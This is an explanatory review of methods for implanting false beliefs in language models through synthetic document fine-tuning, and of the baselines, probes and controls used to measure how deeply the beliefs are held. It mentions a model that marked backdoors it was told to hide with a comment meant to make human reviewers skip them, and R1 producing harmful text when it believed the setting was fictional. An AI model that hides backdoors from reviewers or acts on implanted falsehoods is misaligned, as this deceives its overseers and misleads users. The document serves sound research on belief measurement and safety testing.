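# Controls, baselines and scoring for measuring how deeply language models hold implanted beliefs

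## What is measured when a model is said to believe an implanted fact?

A large language model acquires most of its knowledge of the world during pre-training, when it learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Researchers sometimes want to change that knowledge afterwards, even by replacing something true with something false, mostly for AI safety. A model that recognises a safety test may behave well only during the test, so testers would like it to have a false picture of its situation. Other researchers want to overwrite hazardous knowledge with wrong instructions, or to implant false beliefs that would lead a misbehaving model to expose itself. Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, trained a model on the claim that human reviewers always skip code beneath a comment such as "ignore the below code". When they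 then instructed the model to hide backdoors in its code, it sometimes marked them with that comment.

Many of these uses require the model to rely on the claim in its work and keep to it when the claim is called into doubt, not just recite it when asked. Testing for this is harder than it sounds.

### How synthetic documents implant a fact

Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) further trains a finished model on machine-written documents that all treat a chosen claim as true. The usual example is the oven temperature for baking a cake. The implanted fact is the claim the model is supposed to adopt, here that bakers set the oven to 450°F. The reference fact is the true claim it is meant to replace, that they normally set it to 350°F.

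Implanting a fact begins with a universe context, a description several paragraphs long of a world in which the fact is true. In the cake world, professional bakers preheat to 450°F, use frozen butter and add a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract to the batter. A single sentence would leave too many of the false claim's consequences open. For example, it might not specify whether Earth's year would have a different length if gravity weakened with the cube of distance. The universe context settles such details so that they can be the same in every document.

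A language model draws up a list of key facts from this description. For each fact, it lists types of document that might mention it (a textbook, a news article, an academic paper), comes up with ideas for specific documents of each type, writes them, then criticises and revises its drafts. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) produced 40,000 documents per fact this way in *Believe It or Not*. The documents were about 500 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one), so each fact took about 20 million tokens and cost roughly $80.

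The variety of the documents affects how widely the model uses the claim. When Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 but generated them from fewer distinct prompts, the model answered direct questions about the claim almost as before but used it much less in related matters. Consistency with the universe context also mattered a good deal, but the apparent credibility of the people and institutions in the documents hardly mattered.

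The last step is to train the model to predict the text of the documents, as in pre-training. The model sees no questions and answers about cakes during this training, so when it later tells a user to set the oven to 450°F, it has already generalized the claim from documents to conversation.

Slocum and colleagues mixed the synthetic documents with an equal number of ordinary web pages and opened each synthetic document with a fixed tag that the model sees but is not trained to produce. The model still learns the content, but it learns to bring up the subject when the tag is present. Without these steps, the implanted subject becomes too salient, and the model raises it where the original model would not. One model, trained on a false account of how the drug Relyvrio won the backing of US regulators' advisers, offered Relyvrio as an example when asked how regulators evaluate drugs for rare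 neurological diseases.

Wang and colleagues published the first version of this pipeline in April 2025, together with a set of tests for its results. Their document generation largely followed two earlier projects that had used such documents for other purposes, but they added a revision step, which at first seemed to help enormously. Two months later they reported that, because of a bug, the model writing the first drafts had never received the universe context. Revision had been repairing inconsistent drafts, and its benefit was more modest once the bug was fixed. *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, a set of notes by researchers who generated their documents with Claude Sonnet 4.6, still mostly follows Slocum and colleagues' version of the pipeline.

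### What "belief" means in these experiments

Philosophers have not settled whether language models have beliefs in any rich sense, but the experiments do not depend on an answer. Wang and colleagues use a loose working definition in which a model believes a fact if its behaviour fits that fact across many different situations. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, try to build a single model that believes whatever claim its prompt contains, and they too mean only that the model behaves as if it believed the claim. Slocum and colleagues also examine the model's internals, and use "belief depth" to mean how far an implanted fact behaves like knowledge from ordinary pre-training. "Belief" is therefore shorthand for a model that acts, and represents the claim internally, as if the claim were true.

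Belief depth has three aspects. Generality is whether the model uses the claim wherever it is relevant, even when nobody has mentioned it. A model that answers "450°F" but writes a recipe for 350°F has learned little more than a phrase. Robustness is whether the model maintains the claim under its own scrutiny and when others argue against it. Internal representation is whether the model's activations, the numbers that pass through its layers as it processes text, look the same for the implanted claim as for statements the model takes to be true. Researchers examine activations because a model might learn to act as if a claim were true while still representing it as false, and its answers alone might never reveal this.

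A model can show some aspects of belief in an implanted fact without showing others. Wang and colleagues trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law. The model then used the inverse cube law to solve a physics problem, but chose the inverse square law when given descriptions of both and asked which was true. A plain yes or no to whether it believes the cube law would be hard to interpret.

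There is also no independent way to settle such cases. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that checking whether SDF has worked takes essentially the same techniques as checking whether any model holds a belief. Researchers therefore have to judge the tests by how they perform on cases where the answer is fairly clear.

### Four kinds of fact

Some claims are much harder to implant than others, so Slocum and colleagues sorted their 24 facts into categories by how plausible each should seem to the model beforehand. Two of the categories depend on the knowledge cutoff, the date a model's training data ends.

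| Category | Facts | Example of an implanted fact | What stands against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F | Basic knowledge |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete heals its cracks by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge; the claim sounds plausible until one looks closely |
| BKC (before knowledge cutoff) | 5 | Kansas voters approved an amendment removing abortion protections in August 2022 (they rejected it) | Reports of the event in the training data |
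| AKC (after knowledge cutoff) | 5 | Assad's regime crushed an uprising in December 2024 (the regime fell) | Nothing in the training data |

The grouping is a rule of thumb, and the egregious category is broad. It includes the oven temperature, but also the claims that honeybees break the sound barrier and that Western intelligence agencies made up the Berlin Wall. Slocum and colleagues therefore looked for a finer measure of plausibility. They had the original model choose between the true and the false answer. The probability it gave the false answer predicted fairly well how deeply SDF would implant the fact (an r² near 0.6 on most tests, where 1 would be perfect prediction). Asking the model directly how plausible it found the claim worked less well.

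### The tests

Three tests from Wang and colleagues involve asking the model directly about the fact. One, Open-Ended Belief, uses a question that the model answers in its own words, such as whether the Kansas amendment of August 2022 was passed or defeated. Another, MCQ Distinguish, uses a multiple-choice question with two options, one for the true fact and one for the implanted one, such as whether gravitational attraction follows an inverse square law or an inverse cube law.

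Context Comparison, which Wang and colleagues called Generative Distinguish, is the harshest of the three. The model reads two universe contexts, one for the implanted fact and one for the reference fact, and has to reason about which is more likely to be true. This is harsh because the model sees the truth alongside the implanted fact and so has every chance to recognise it. For example, it may have to decide whether bakers use 350°F and room-temperature butter or 450°F and frozen butter.

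Slocum and colleagues added three tests of generality, in which the fact matters but is not the subject of the question.

- Downstream tasks give the model a job to do, such as writing the code for a smart oven or a web page with a baking recipe.
- Causal implications ask about a consequence of the fact without mentioning the fact: what safety rules about heat should a commercial bakery kitchen follow?
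- Fermi estimates ask for a back-of-the-envelope calculation. How much do bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment? The answer depends on how long ovens last, which depends in turn on how hot they run.

The challenge tests measure robustness. In one, the system prompt (the standing instructions a model reads before the user's first message) states that the model has just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. The model then gets an ordinary open-ended question, such as the one about Kansas. In another, the model reads a passage that asserts the implanted fact and has to say what is false in it. The most strenuous is a four-turn debate in which a second model, Claude 4 Sonnet, looks for contradictions, for example by asking how a vote as close as 52 to 48 could have triggered an abortion ban at once. A further experiment made the model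 reason at greater length before answering, to see whether it would then reject the claim.

In every test with free-text answers, another language model judges whether each answer agrees with the implanted fact or the reference fact. It labels an answer "ambiguous" if the answer does not clearly agree with either.

A truth probe is a simple classifier that learns to tell true statements from false ones by the activations they produce in the model. It needs no judge because it doesn't rely on the model's own answers. Slocum and colleagues trained theirs on 200 statements about unrelated matters, such as whether a name belongs to a company or a plant. They then applied it to both answers to a two-option question, such as "inverse cube" and "inverse square" for a question about gravity. They counted an implanted fact as believed only if the probe classified the false answer as true and the true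 answer as false. Sutradhar and Roger instead used a Jacobian lens, a tool that translates activations into words, to measure how strongly words like "false" and "wrong" came up while the model was answering.

### The experiment of Slocum and colleagues

The main experiment runs these tests on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. Slocum and colleagues implanted one fact at a time, so each of the 24 facts has its own fine-tuned model, trained on 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 web documents. They compared four arms, that is, four versions of the model that face the same questions:

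- the unmodified model;
- a prompted model, which has had no extra training but reads a system prompt written to convince it of the fact;
- a mechanistically edited model;
- the SDF model.

Mechanistic editing changes a model's weights directly instead of training it on text. It assumes that particular components store particular associations, so that one can find where "the best temperature for baking a cake" leads to "350°F" and change the answer to "450°F". AlphaEdit, the method in this experiment, first searches for the layer that holds the existing fact. It records the activations there for the subject, the old answer and the new answer, then computes a small change to one weight matrix so that the subject retrieves the new answer. To protect the model's other knowledge, it allows only changes that preserve the layer's response to a large sample of Wikipedia text.

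Mechanistic editing suits short statements with a subject and an object, such as "the capital of France is Paris", far better than several paragraphs about an invented referendum. Slocum and colleagues broke each universe context into single-sentence claims. A claim like "The amendment passed by 52%-48%" is short, but nothing in it connects it to Kansas. When the context is put back, the edit becomes tied to the surrounding words as well as to the subject. Mechanistic editing did poorly on nearly every test, and extra rewrites of each claim did not consistently help. These results concern long, many-sided claims and leave open how well the method handles the one-line facts it was designed for.

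The team tried several variants of all three methods and reported the best version of each. This makes the comparison fairer, since a careless prompt would have been a very easy baseline for SDF to beat.

### Why a raw score is not enough

Suppose that 90% of a model's answers agree with the implanted fact after training. If 85% already agreed before training, the training had very little effect. These figures are hypothetical, but the unmodified Llama did often choose the false version of AKC facts, because the real events were surprising and the false version seemed more likely.

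A high score can also come from a model that is only pretending to believe the claim. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, a forum post that replicates part of the work of Wang and colleagues, describes a test in which a model was instructed to pretend that honey spoils quickly. The model scored 100% on all four of the question-based tests that Wang and colleagues had proposed. A single answer can be just as uninformative. Slocum and colleagues implanted an invented theory about traders and Fibonacci ratios, then asked which courses a finance degree should require. The SDF model and a model that had only read about the theory's fictitious discoverer, Dr. Elena Marconi, in its prompt both recommended psychology and cited her.

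Low scores are also hard to interpret. If a model gives up an implanted fact in half of its debates, that suggests a shallow belief only if the same opponent argues it out of true facts less often. A probe that picks out an implanted fact may be detecting traces of the synthetic documents rather than falsehood. Telling the two apart requires training a model on true facts in the same way and checking whether the probe picks those out too.

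## What does the unmodified model already say, and how firmly does it hold what it really knows?

The unmodified model serves as a control in two ways. Its answers to the test questions show how much a model agrees with the fact before it is implanted. The unmodified model also has real knowledge of many of the same subjects, so researchers can challenge that knowledge the way they challenge an implanted belief and see how much of it the model still holds.

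### Agreement before any training

The starting score matters most for AKC facts, where the real events were so surprising that the unmodified Llama often preferred the false version. If a model's training data end before December 2024, they describe Assad only as Syria's ruler. When asked about Syrian politics in 2025, the model will probably describe him as still in power, as he is in the implanted story. Its answer can therefore match the story even if the model has no belief about a failed uprising.

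A model that agrees with a claim out of ignorance can give the same answer as one that believes it. After training, the model may give the same answer for a new reason, and subtracting the old score from the new one would show no change. Questions about details that nobody could guess avoid this problem. For example, in the implanted story, the rebel commander Abu Mohammed al-Golani reportedly dies on December 8, a detail that an unmodified model would be unlikely to come up with.

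Sutradhar and Roger also have an AKC category, but theirs contains invented events. In one, the physics laboratory CERN announces in March 2026 that it has discovered a "chrono force" that acts only on particles moving faster than 0.9 times the speed of light. The model has no information that contradicts this either, but it has no reason to guess it. Two AKC facts can therefore start from very different scores.

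Only two of the five AKC facts listed in the appendix to Slocum and colleagues' paper are plainly false. One is about Assad, and the other claims that US tariffs were never implemented. The remaining three describe events that happened, at least in outline. A gunman killed Melissa Hortman and wounded John Hoffman, both Minnesota legislators, on June 14, 2025. Turkish police detained Istanbul's mayor, Ekrem İmamoğlu, on March 19, 2025, although the list gives the date as March 15. Physicists at Aalto University in Finland announced a new quantum theory of gravity in May 2025, though it may not be the breakthrough that the entry describes.

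The most likely explanation is an error in the list, which may give the true version of those three events instead of the implanted one. Elsewhere in the paper, Slocum and colleagues write that in the false versions, the events did not occur. The high starting score also suggests an error, since an unmodified model would have little reason to suppose that someone had shot two particular legislators. If the team did train models on the claims as listed, three of the five "false facts" were largely true, and those results show how well SDF teaches recent news. Either way, the model's training data contradict neither version, so it had no knowledge to overwrite, and the AKC scores are weak evidence about whether SDF can overwrite knowledge.

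A question's wording can also lead a model to agree with an implanted belief. One of the downstream tasks is to improve a trading algorithm, and the prompt includes the observation that retail traders seem to cluster their orders around "certain percentage-based retracement levels". That is a good part of the implanted theory about Fibonacci ratios. Real traders use these ratios too, and the mechanistically edited model planned alerts around Fibonacci levels without mentioning the invented theory. A judge could easily mistake some of this for belief in the theory. Running the unmodified model on the same task shows how much of the apparent belief comes from the wording and ordinary knowledge together.

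Testing the unmodified model can even show that an instrument doesn't work. Slocum and colleagues trained their truth probes on two-option questions and also tried them on short conversations in which the assistant states either the true or the implanted fact. The probes classified many implanted facts as true in the SDF and prompted models, but they did much the same in the unmodified model, which had not been trained or told to believe anything false. The team concluded that the probes may not generalize well to conversations.

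Sutradhar and Roger used their original model, Qwen3-8B, to calibrate the Jacobian lens. At each position in the text, they counted how many of the lens's ten highest-ranked words were on a list of words such as "false" and "mistaken". Just after the original model had read a false fact in its prompt, the count averaged 0.534 over the middle layers, compared with 0.007 for a true fact. These two averages are the reference points for other scores. An SDF model reading the fact it was trained on scored 0.006, about the same as the original model reading a true fact.

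SDF models also scored only 0.324 on facts they had not been trained on but other SDF models had. So about two fifths of the fall from 0.534 to 0.006 occurred without training on the fact being tested. If the unmodified model were the only baseline, the whole fall would look like an effect of the implanted belief.

### Plausibility before training and belief after it

The unmodified model's initial beliefs also affect the final score. To predict how deeply SDF would implant a fact, Slocum and colleagues used either the unmodified model's plausibility rating or the probability it gave the false answer. The ratings ran from 1 (inconceivable) through 5 (false but conceivable) to 10 (true).

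The probabilities came from the two-option questions in MCQ Distinguish. For each question, the team recorded the log-probabilities the model gave the true and false options, and normalised them so that only their relative size counted. They then averaged the result for the false option over all the questions about each fact. To see how well each measure predicted the scores after SDF, they fitted an S-shaped curve, which keeps predictions between 0 and 1.

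The log-probability accounted for about 60% of the variation between facts on most tests (r² near 0.6). The model's own rating may have done worse because ratings are coarse. If the model gives one false option a probability of 1 in 100 and another 1 in a million, it may well rate both claims as plainly false, even though their log-probabilities are far apart.

The 60% figure concerns the score after training, not the change that training produced. A fact that starts at 60% agreement will probably end high even if the documents have little effect, and this alone would create some correlation. For MCQ Distinguish, the overlap is direct because the same questions supply both the prediction and the outcome. It is unclear how much of the 60% comes from this.

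The difference between level and change also helps explain an apparent contradiction. *What happens when you train models on false facts*, a forum post, used a truth probe to measure the probability that two small Llama models assigned to various statements being true, before and after SDF. The table gives the probe's readings for the three implanted claims in the larger, 8-billion-parameter model.

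| Implanted claim | Before SDF | After SDF | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| False instructions for baking cakes | 0.09 | 0.47 | +0.38 |
| Results in mathematics depend on location | 0.40 | 0.94 | +0.54 |
| Astronomers discovered a new dwarf planet in 2024 | 0.85 | 0.94 | +0.09 |

The dwarf planet claim ended with twice the score of the cake instructions, but its score had changed only a quarter as much. These two claims therefore fit the idea that plausible facts are easier to implant if we compare final scores, but contradict it if we compare how much the scores changed.

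The post found a similar pattern in statements that should become more likely once the model believes the claim. Those with the lowest starting scores rose the most (a rank correlation of −0.67 between starting score and change). The post concludes that extreme confidence does not make a belief stable. But the pattern arises partly because a statement that starts at 0.95 has almost no room to rise. Unrelated statements showed no such trend, so the pattern is less likely to be only noise.

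All three claims counted as egregious, but their starting scores ranged from 0.09 to 0.85. The mathematics claim's score of 0.40 is odd, and is probably due more to the probe than to any uncertainty in the model about arithmetic. A category label is therefore a poor substitute for measuring each fact's starting score.

For the same reason, results cannot be compared directly when the facts differ in plausibility. If one team reaches 70% with a false oven temperature and another reaches 90% with a failed uprising, the second team's method may still be worse. Averages over many facts have the same problem when the mix of plausibility differs. Nine of Slocum and colleagues' 24 facts are egregious, whereas Sutradhar and Roger drew equally on all four categories for their bank of facts, so the same method could score differently on the two sets. Sutradhar and Roger report each result by category,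 partly because most egregious facts are hard to implant.

### Raw differences and normalised gains

The simplest correction is to subtract the unmodified model's score from the edited model's score. This raw difference is easy to understand, but it penalises facts that start high, because they have less room to improve. A normalised gain divides the improvement by the room available:

normalised gain = (edited − unmodified) / (ceiling − unmodified)

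The ceiling is the highest score one could reasonably expect, such as the score the same test gives for facts the model really knows. The index is an illustration, and neither Slocum and colleagues nor Sutradhar and Roger report it. The next table uses invented scores and a ceiling of 0.95 throughout.

| Unmodified | Edited | Raw difference | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.85 / 0.90 = 0.94 |
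| 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.30 / 0.35 = 0.86 |
| 0.93 | 0.90 | −0.03 | −0.03 / 0.02 = −1.50 |

The raw difference is almost three times as large for the fact that started at 0.05 as for the one that started at 0.60. The normalised gains are close, because each intervention covered most of the remaining distance. Neither is the single correct measure, since the raw difference measures how many answers changed and the normalised gain measures how much of the possible change took place.

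The index becomes unreliable when the unmodified score is close to the ceiling, as in the last row. The score there fell by three points after editing, which could easily be chance, yet the gain came out at −1.50. The division multiplies any error in the edited score by 1 / (ceiling − unmodified), which is about 1.1 for a fact that starts at 0.05, 2.9 at 0.60, and 50 at 0.93. If the edited score in the last row had been 0.94 instead of 0.90, the gain would have been +0.50.

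The readings in *What happens when you train models on false facts* would cause this problem. Before SDF, the probe gave plainly true statements an average score of 0.90 in the 8-billion-parameter model. With that average as the ceiling, the dwarf planet claim's gain is 0.09 / 0.05, or 1.8, which is almost twice the maximum possible gain. In the smaller model, the claim and the true statements both started at 0.94, so the formula divides by zero. For facts like these, it is better to report the two scores side by side without the index.

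Another solution is to choose only claims that the original model rejects. Sutradhar and Roger did this with claims from two public datasets, one of statements that Wikipedia refutes and one of deliberately altered facts about well-known people and things. They took 300 candidates from each, kept those the model rejected, and picked 25 per dataset that were clearly false and well formed, including the claims that Kuching is a province of Taiwan and that Harriet Tubman was born in Barnstable. Prior agreement then explains little of the model's agreement after training. However, this selection leaves out plausible falsehoods, so the results may not apply to them.

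### Genuine knowledge under the same challenge

To interpret how the model responds when someone challenges it, one needs to know how it treats its genuine knowledge under similar pressure, which a starting score does not measure.

Slocum and colleagues tested this by simulating a web search. They put an SDF model in a fictional agent setting and asked it an open-ended question about the implanted fact. They also wrote the start of its response, in which the model calls a search tool and gets back the full universe context for the true version of the fact. The model then finished the answer, and its belief in the implanted fact dropped substantially.

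The team also ran the experiment in reverse. They gave the unmodified model the same kind of question and the same imitation search, except that the tool now returned the false universe context. The unmodified model knows that bakers use 350°F, yet it moved a long way towards the false version. For most types of fact, it adopted the falsehood about as often as the SDF model returned to the truth. The SDF model's return to the truth therefore does not by itself show that the implanted belief was shallow, or that the old knowledge needed only a reminder.

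Slocum and colleagues therefore attribute the drop to a general sensitivity to authoritative evidence in the prompt, whichever way it points. The same text had the least effect in the system prompt, more in a user message, and the most as a search result. User messages had more effect when they sounded more confident and authoritative.

All of these had much more effect than argument. When the team pointed out that an implanted fact clashed with other facts about the world, SDF models usually kept the implanted fact, often with a vague remark that the matter required "a nuanced understanding". A complete alternative account from an apparently reliable source did change their answers.

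A drop in belief under challenge is evidence of shallowness only to the extent that it exceeds the drop for genuine knowledge. Suppose a challenge lowers belief in an implanted fact from 90% to 40%. If it also lowers belief in comparable true facts from 95% to 45%, both have dropped by 50 points, and the result is no evidence that the implanted belief is shallower. If belief in the true facts falls only to 85%, the implanted fact has lost 40 points more, and that difference needs to be explained.

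The reversed experiment is a good control because it uses the same subjects in both directions, but it has some weaknesses. A challenge that overturns nearly every belief cannot separate deep beliefs from shallow ones. AKC facts do not belong in the comparison, since the unmodified model has no knowledge of those events to give up. The two directions are also not quite equal, because the true search result agrees with what the SDF model learned in pre-training. If any of that knowledge survives, the SDF model is easier to persuade, so similar movement in both directions suggests, if anything, that the implanted belief is held slightly more firmly than the real one.

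The same comparison would help with other challenges. In one used by Sutradhar and Roger, a user twice tells the model that it is wrong, the second time claiming to have checked authoritative references. The original model held on to a false fact given in its prompt in 0.6% of these conversations, compared with 47% to 55% for the models they had trained. To judge whether 47% is high or low, we would want to know how often the original model holds on to a true fact after the same two rebuttals.

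The comparison has to use drops measured on the same model, because models differ in how readily they follow the context they are given. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) paired facts about the world with differently worded expressions of belief and tested 16 unmodified models on them. Larger models followed the context less than smaller ones, and models trained to follow instructions followed it less than models that were only pre-trained.

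*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* argues that whether a belief shifts with context probably depends mostly on its content, and much less on whether it came from pre-training or SDF. If so, the true facts used for comparison should be similar to the implanted ones in subject and in how well established they are. For example, an obscure fact about Roman concrete is a fairer comparison for the methane claim than the capital of France.

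The drop matters to anyone who wants to use an implanted belief, even if genuine knowledge would have dropped just as far. An agent that browses the web may find a full account of the truth and abandon the implanted fact, however deeply the agent believed it. Slocum and colleagues therefore advise keeping detailed contrary evidence away from such models, especially when they work autonomously.

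## What can a system prompt achieve without any training?

A model can act on a false claim simply because its prompt contains the claim. If the system prompt states that professional bakers set their ovens to 450°F, the model can refer to that sentence throughout the writing of a recipe. Its weights have not changed and still encode 350°F, so the model goes back to that temperature once the prompt is removed.

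This makes the prompted model the key comparison for SDF. Nothing was implanted in its weights, so researchers know that its old knowledge is intact and that its answers about the claim come from the prompt. If it scores as high as the SDF model on a test, that test alone cannot show that SDF implanted the claim deeply. The SDF model's belief may still be deep, but showing this requires a test on which the two models differ.

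### Building the prompt

Slocum and colleagues had Claude 4.5 Sonnet write 20 system prompts meant to be as convincing as possible. They scored all 20 on Context Comparison and used the highest-scoring one for all the results they reported.

They also tried two other kinds of prompt. One contained only the false universe context. The other, known as many-shot prompting, followed that context with 20 invented exchanges between a user and the assistant. In eight of these, the assistant answered a question about the implanted fact as if the fact were true. In the other twelve, it answered unrelated questions correctly, so that the model would stay truthful in general. The best of Claude's 20 prompts worked best, many-shot prompting came second, and the context alone came last. Some of the difference between first and last may be because Claude's prompt was selected from 20, while only one version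 of the context was tried.

Picking the best prompt by its test score biases the comparison, in a direction that depends on the test. On Context Comparison, the test used to pick the prompt, it makes prompting look better than it is. Suppose all 20 prompts are equally good, with a true score of 50%, and each gets 40 questions. Chance alone would give the scores a standard deviation of about 8 points, and the highest of the 20 would on average be about 15 points too high. These numbers are invented, but the bias on this test always favours prompting, so SDF's lead there is probably larger than it looks. Choosing the prompt on half of the questions and scoring it on the other half would remove this bias.

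Selecting the prompt by its Context Comparison score puts prompting at a slight disadvantage on the other tests. Another of the 20 prompts might have held up longer in a debate despite scoring lower on Context Comparison. The effect is probably small, because Context Comparison already presents the model with the truth, and the prompt that scores best there should be fairly resilient on other tests.

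Prompting is also at a disadvantage because of its position. A system prompt has less influence than a search result with the same text, so it doesn't show the most that text in the context can do. The main comparison also favored SDF, because the team had developed the SDF pipeline by trying variations on Llama 3.3 70B, the model used in that comparison. On Gemma and Qwen models of similar size, SDF sometimes scored about 20 points lower on MCQ Distinguish and Context Comparison.

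Adding a persuasive prompt to a model already trained with SDF does not help much. Slocum and colleagues found that the prompt raised agreement slightly for subtle and BKC facts and lowered it significantly for egregious ones. Perhaps arguing hard for an absurd claim mostly signals to the model that the claim is disputed.

### Where prompting keeps up with SDF

The prompted model did well on the tests of generality and fell behind once someone questioned the claim.

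| Test | Prompted model | SDF model |
|---|---|---|
| Downstream tasks | Uses the claim, except for egregious facts | Much the same |
| Causal implications and Fermi estimates | Uses the claim | Uses the claim |
| Open-ended questions in four other languages | Same as in English | Same as in English |
| Standard truth probe | High for most facts, except the most egregious | Much the same |
| Context Comparison | Low for egregious facts | Also low for egregious facts |
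| Instruction to scrutinise its beliefs | Drops substantially | Drops slightly |
| Critique of a text that asserts the claim | Often identifies the falsehood | Misses it, except for the least plausible facts |
| Four-turn debate | Often abandons the claim | Usually keeps it |

Some of the similarity in the upper rows may be superficial. One Fermi question was how much tuition revenue universities in the northeastern United States earn from graduate programmes that combine psychology and finance. The prompted model's answer mentioned the invented Fibonacci theory as a reason for the growth of such programmes, but its estimate was $23 million, close to the $23.4 million from the mechanistically edited model, whose answer never mentioned the theory. The SDF model's answer based its whole account of demand on the theory and gave an estimate of $66 million. Such estimates vary a lot between attempts,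 so three answers are weak evidence. But the theory may have entered the prompted model's text without affecting its arithmetic, and a judge looking for mentions of the theory could easily miss this.

More surprisingly, for most facts, a prompt alone was enough to make the truth probe classify the false answer as true and the true answer as false. The prompted model's weights still held the truth, so the probe cannot have been detecting only what the weights store. It may instead respond to whatever the model is treating as true in the current conversation. Consistent with this, when Slocum and colleagues told the models to scrutinise their beliefs and applied the probe again, the implanted belief fell more in the prompted model than in the SDF model. Without that extra step, the probe results would not have shown any advantage of SDF over a well-written prompt.

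The team also varied how much information the system prompt gave the models about their situation. The mildest prompt only told the model to examine its knowledge before answering. A stronger one added that some of its recent responses had supported a false belief, and the strongest added that it had been fine-tuned to believe something false. Even the mildest prompt lowered the prompted model's score substantially while barely affecting the SDF model's. With more information, the SDF model's score fell slightly, far less than the prompted model's.

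The answers about the Kansas referendum are an example. In the implanted story, the amendment is called "Value the Unborn". When told that it had just been fine-tuned on something false, the prompted model answered that voters had rejected the amendment, and gave its real name, "Value Them Both". When asked to criticise a text containing the false story, it added that 59% of voters had opposed the amendment. Neither the real name nor the 59% figure is in the implanted story, so the model must have retrieved them from its own knowledge. The SDF model repeated the false result in both tests. Its only criticism of the text was a muddled remark about whether the courts were still blocking the six-week abortion ban.

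But the prompted model also had an easier task, because the false claim was in its prompt, where it could treat the claim as suspicious text and set it aside. Its answer even included the words "to correct the initial statement", although the user had made no statement. An SDF model has no such text to distrust, so it would have to suspect something that seems to be its own knowledge, without knowing which part. The scrutiny test therefore measures whether the true fact is still retrievable and whether the model can tell where the false one came from. Both matter to someone who wants the false belief to last. But if the question is whether SDF erased the old knowledge, a pass by an SDF model shows only that the instruction did not bring that knowledge back.

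The outcome was less clear in debates. The prompted model defended the Kansas story for two turns, then conceded that its account did not entirely make sense but still maintained that the amendment had passed. In its last reply it stopped defending the claim, called its own narrative "problematic" and apologised, but never said that voters had in fact defeated the amendment.

### Belief or role-play?

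A model given a false claim in its system prompt might play along without believing it, and a fine-tuned model might have learned to do the same. The forum post about honey objected that existing measures of belief cannot distinguish a model that believes a claim from one that is acting as if it did.

The post's experiments support the objection well. The author trained Llama 3.3 70B on 10,000 documents claiming that honey spoils quickly. The trained model scored roughly 50% to 80% on the four question-based tests, while the unmodified model scored almost zero. A system prompt that only stated the claim did badly, except on multiple-choice questions that left out the true answer.

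The author then added ten examples to the prompt, each with a false claim and an answer that went along with it. When the claims were common misconceptions, such as that glass is a slow-flowing liquid, the model agreed more often on open-ended questions but hardly more on two-option ones. When the claims were absurd, such as that Alexis de Tocqueville was the first US president, the prompted model overtook the fine-tuned one on all four tests. The absurd examples worked better because they made it clearer that the model was supposed to pretend, even though they should make a prompt less persuasive. When the author then told the model outright to pretend, the score rose to 100%.

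It is arguably unfair to judge the tests by whether a model told to pretend can pass them. A pregnancy test can be good even though someone could fool it by adding hormones to the sample, and questions about belief work well enough when nobody has told the model to pretend. The post accepts this for models in ordinary use. But researchers comparing ways to implant beliefs keep whichever scores highest, so they could select one that works by getting the model to play along. The model might play along without being told to, since models sometimes treat a flat statement of something implausible as a cue for role-play.

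In a similar control, Slocum and colleagues gave the unmodified model the false universe context and told it to pretend the context was true and answer all questions accordingly. The model scored well on Open-Ended Belief and MCQ Distinguish, as in the honey experiment, but poorly once they also told it to scrutinise its own reasoning. SDF models changed much less under that instruction, so they do not behave like a model following an order to pretend.

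In the honey experiment, by contrast, the pretending model still scored at or near 100% after a warning that it had just been fine-tuned on something false. The most likely reason for the difference is that both prompts contain conflicting instructions, and small differences in wording or order determine which of them the model follows. If so, the scrutiny test is much better at exposing pretence than at ruling it out, because a model that drops the claim under scrutiny has probably been pretending, but one that keeps it may just be pretending more obediently.

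#### Harm as a test for pretence

Another approach is to ask questions where pretending to believe a false claim would hurt someone. Companies train their models to avoid harming users, so a model that knows the claim is false should stop pretending. The honey post tested this with the claim that bleach is an effective sports drink, using questions from imaginary users who clearly intended to drink it undiluted.

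Every version of the model scored low, and the pretending model scored highest, at about 20%. But the fine-tuned model had also done badly on ordinary questions about bleach, so it had probably never learned the claim properly. One commenter suspected that some of the synthetic documents contradicted the claim, and suggested using claims that are harmless alone but dangerous when combined with something else. For instance, if uranium were lighter than air, it might seem safe to jump off a building on a uranium surfboard.

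Slocum and colleagues had more success with their own facts. They put the pretending model and the SDF models in scenarios where the false answer would do real harm. The pretending model had agreed with the false facts at a high rate on ordinary tests, but in these scenarios it agreed with the subtle and BKC facts much less often than the SDF models did. This is the best evidence in the paper against the role-play explanation, because the scenarios give the model a reason to stop pretending without telling it to doubt anything. The evidence does not extend to the egregious facts, where the role-play explanation was most plausible.

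*To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* applies the same idea to pretence that comes from training. Its synthetic documents said that Qwen3 believes a claim X "even though X is false". After training on them, Qwen3-32B acted to a moderate extent as though X were true, but did so much less when X would harm the user. Putting the same information in the prompt had no effect. SDF can therefore teach a model to act on a claim that its training documents call false, so the role-play objection is more than theoretical. The harm test was able to distinguish this pretence from belief.

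Harm is still an imperfect test, because a model's aversion to harm does not always override the role it is playing. The honey post describes a case in which DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 noted that it was in a fictional setting and produced harmful text anyway.

#### Training a model to pretend

If SDF merely taught models to pretend, openly training a model to pretend might have the same result. Slocum and colleagues tested this by training a model on conversations about the false facts. A system prompt at the top of each conversation labelled the facts as false and told the model to pretend they were true. When they removed the system prompt and questioned the model as usual, it no longer gave the false answers.

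The team's explanation is that the training changed the part of the model that handles role-play but not its ordinary beliefs. A simpler one is that the model learned to give false answers only when told to pretend. Either way, the model needed the instruction, whereas SDF models give false answers without one. The format also mattered. When a similar instruction was placed at the top of synthetic documents instead of conversations, the model still picked up some of the false beliefs, though none of the egregious ones.

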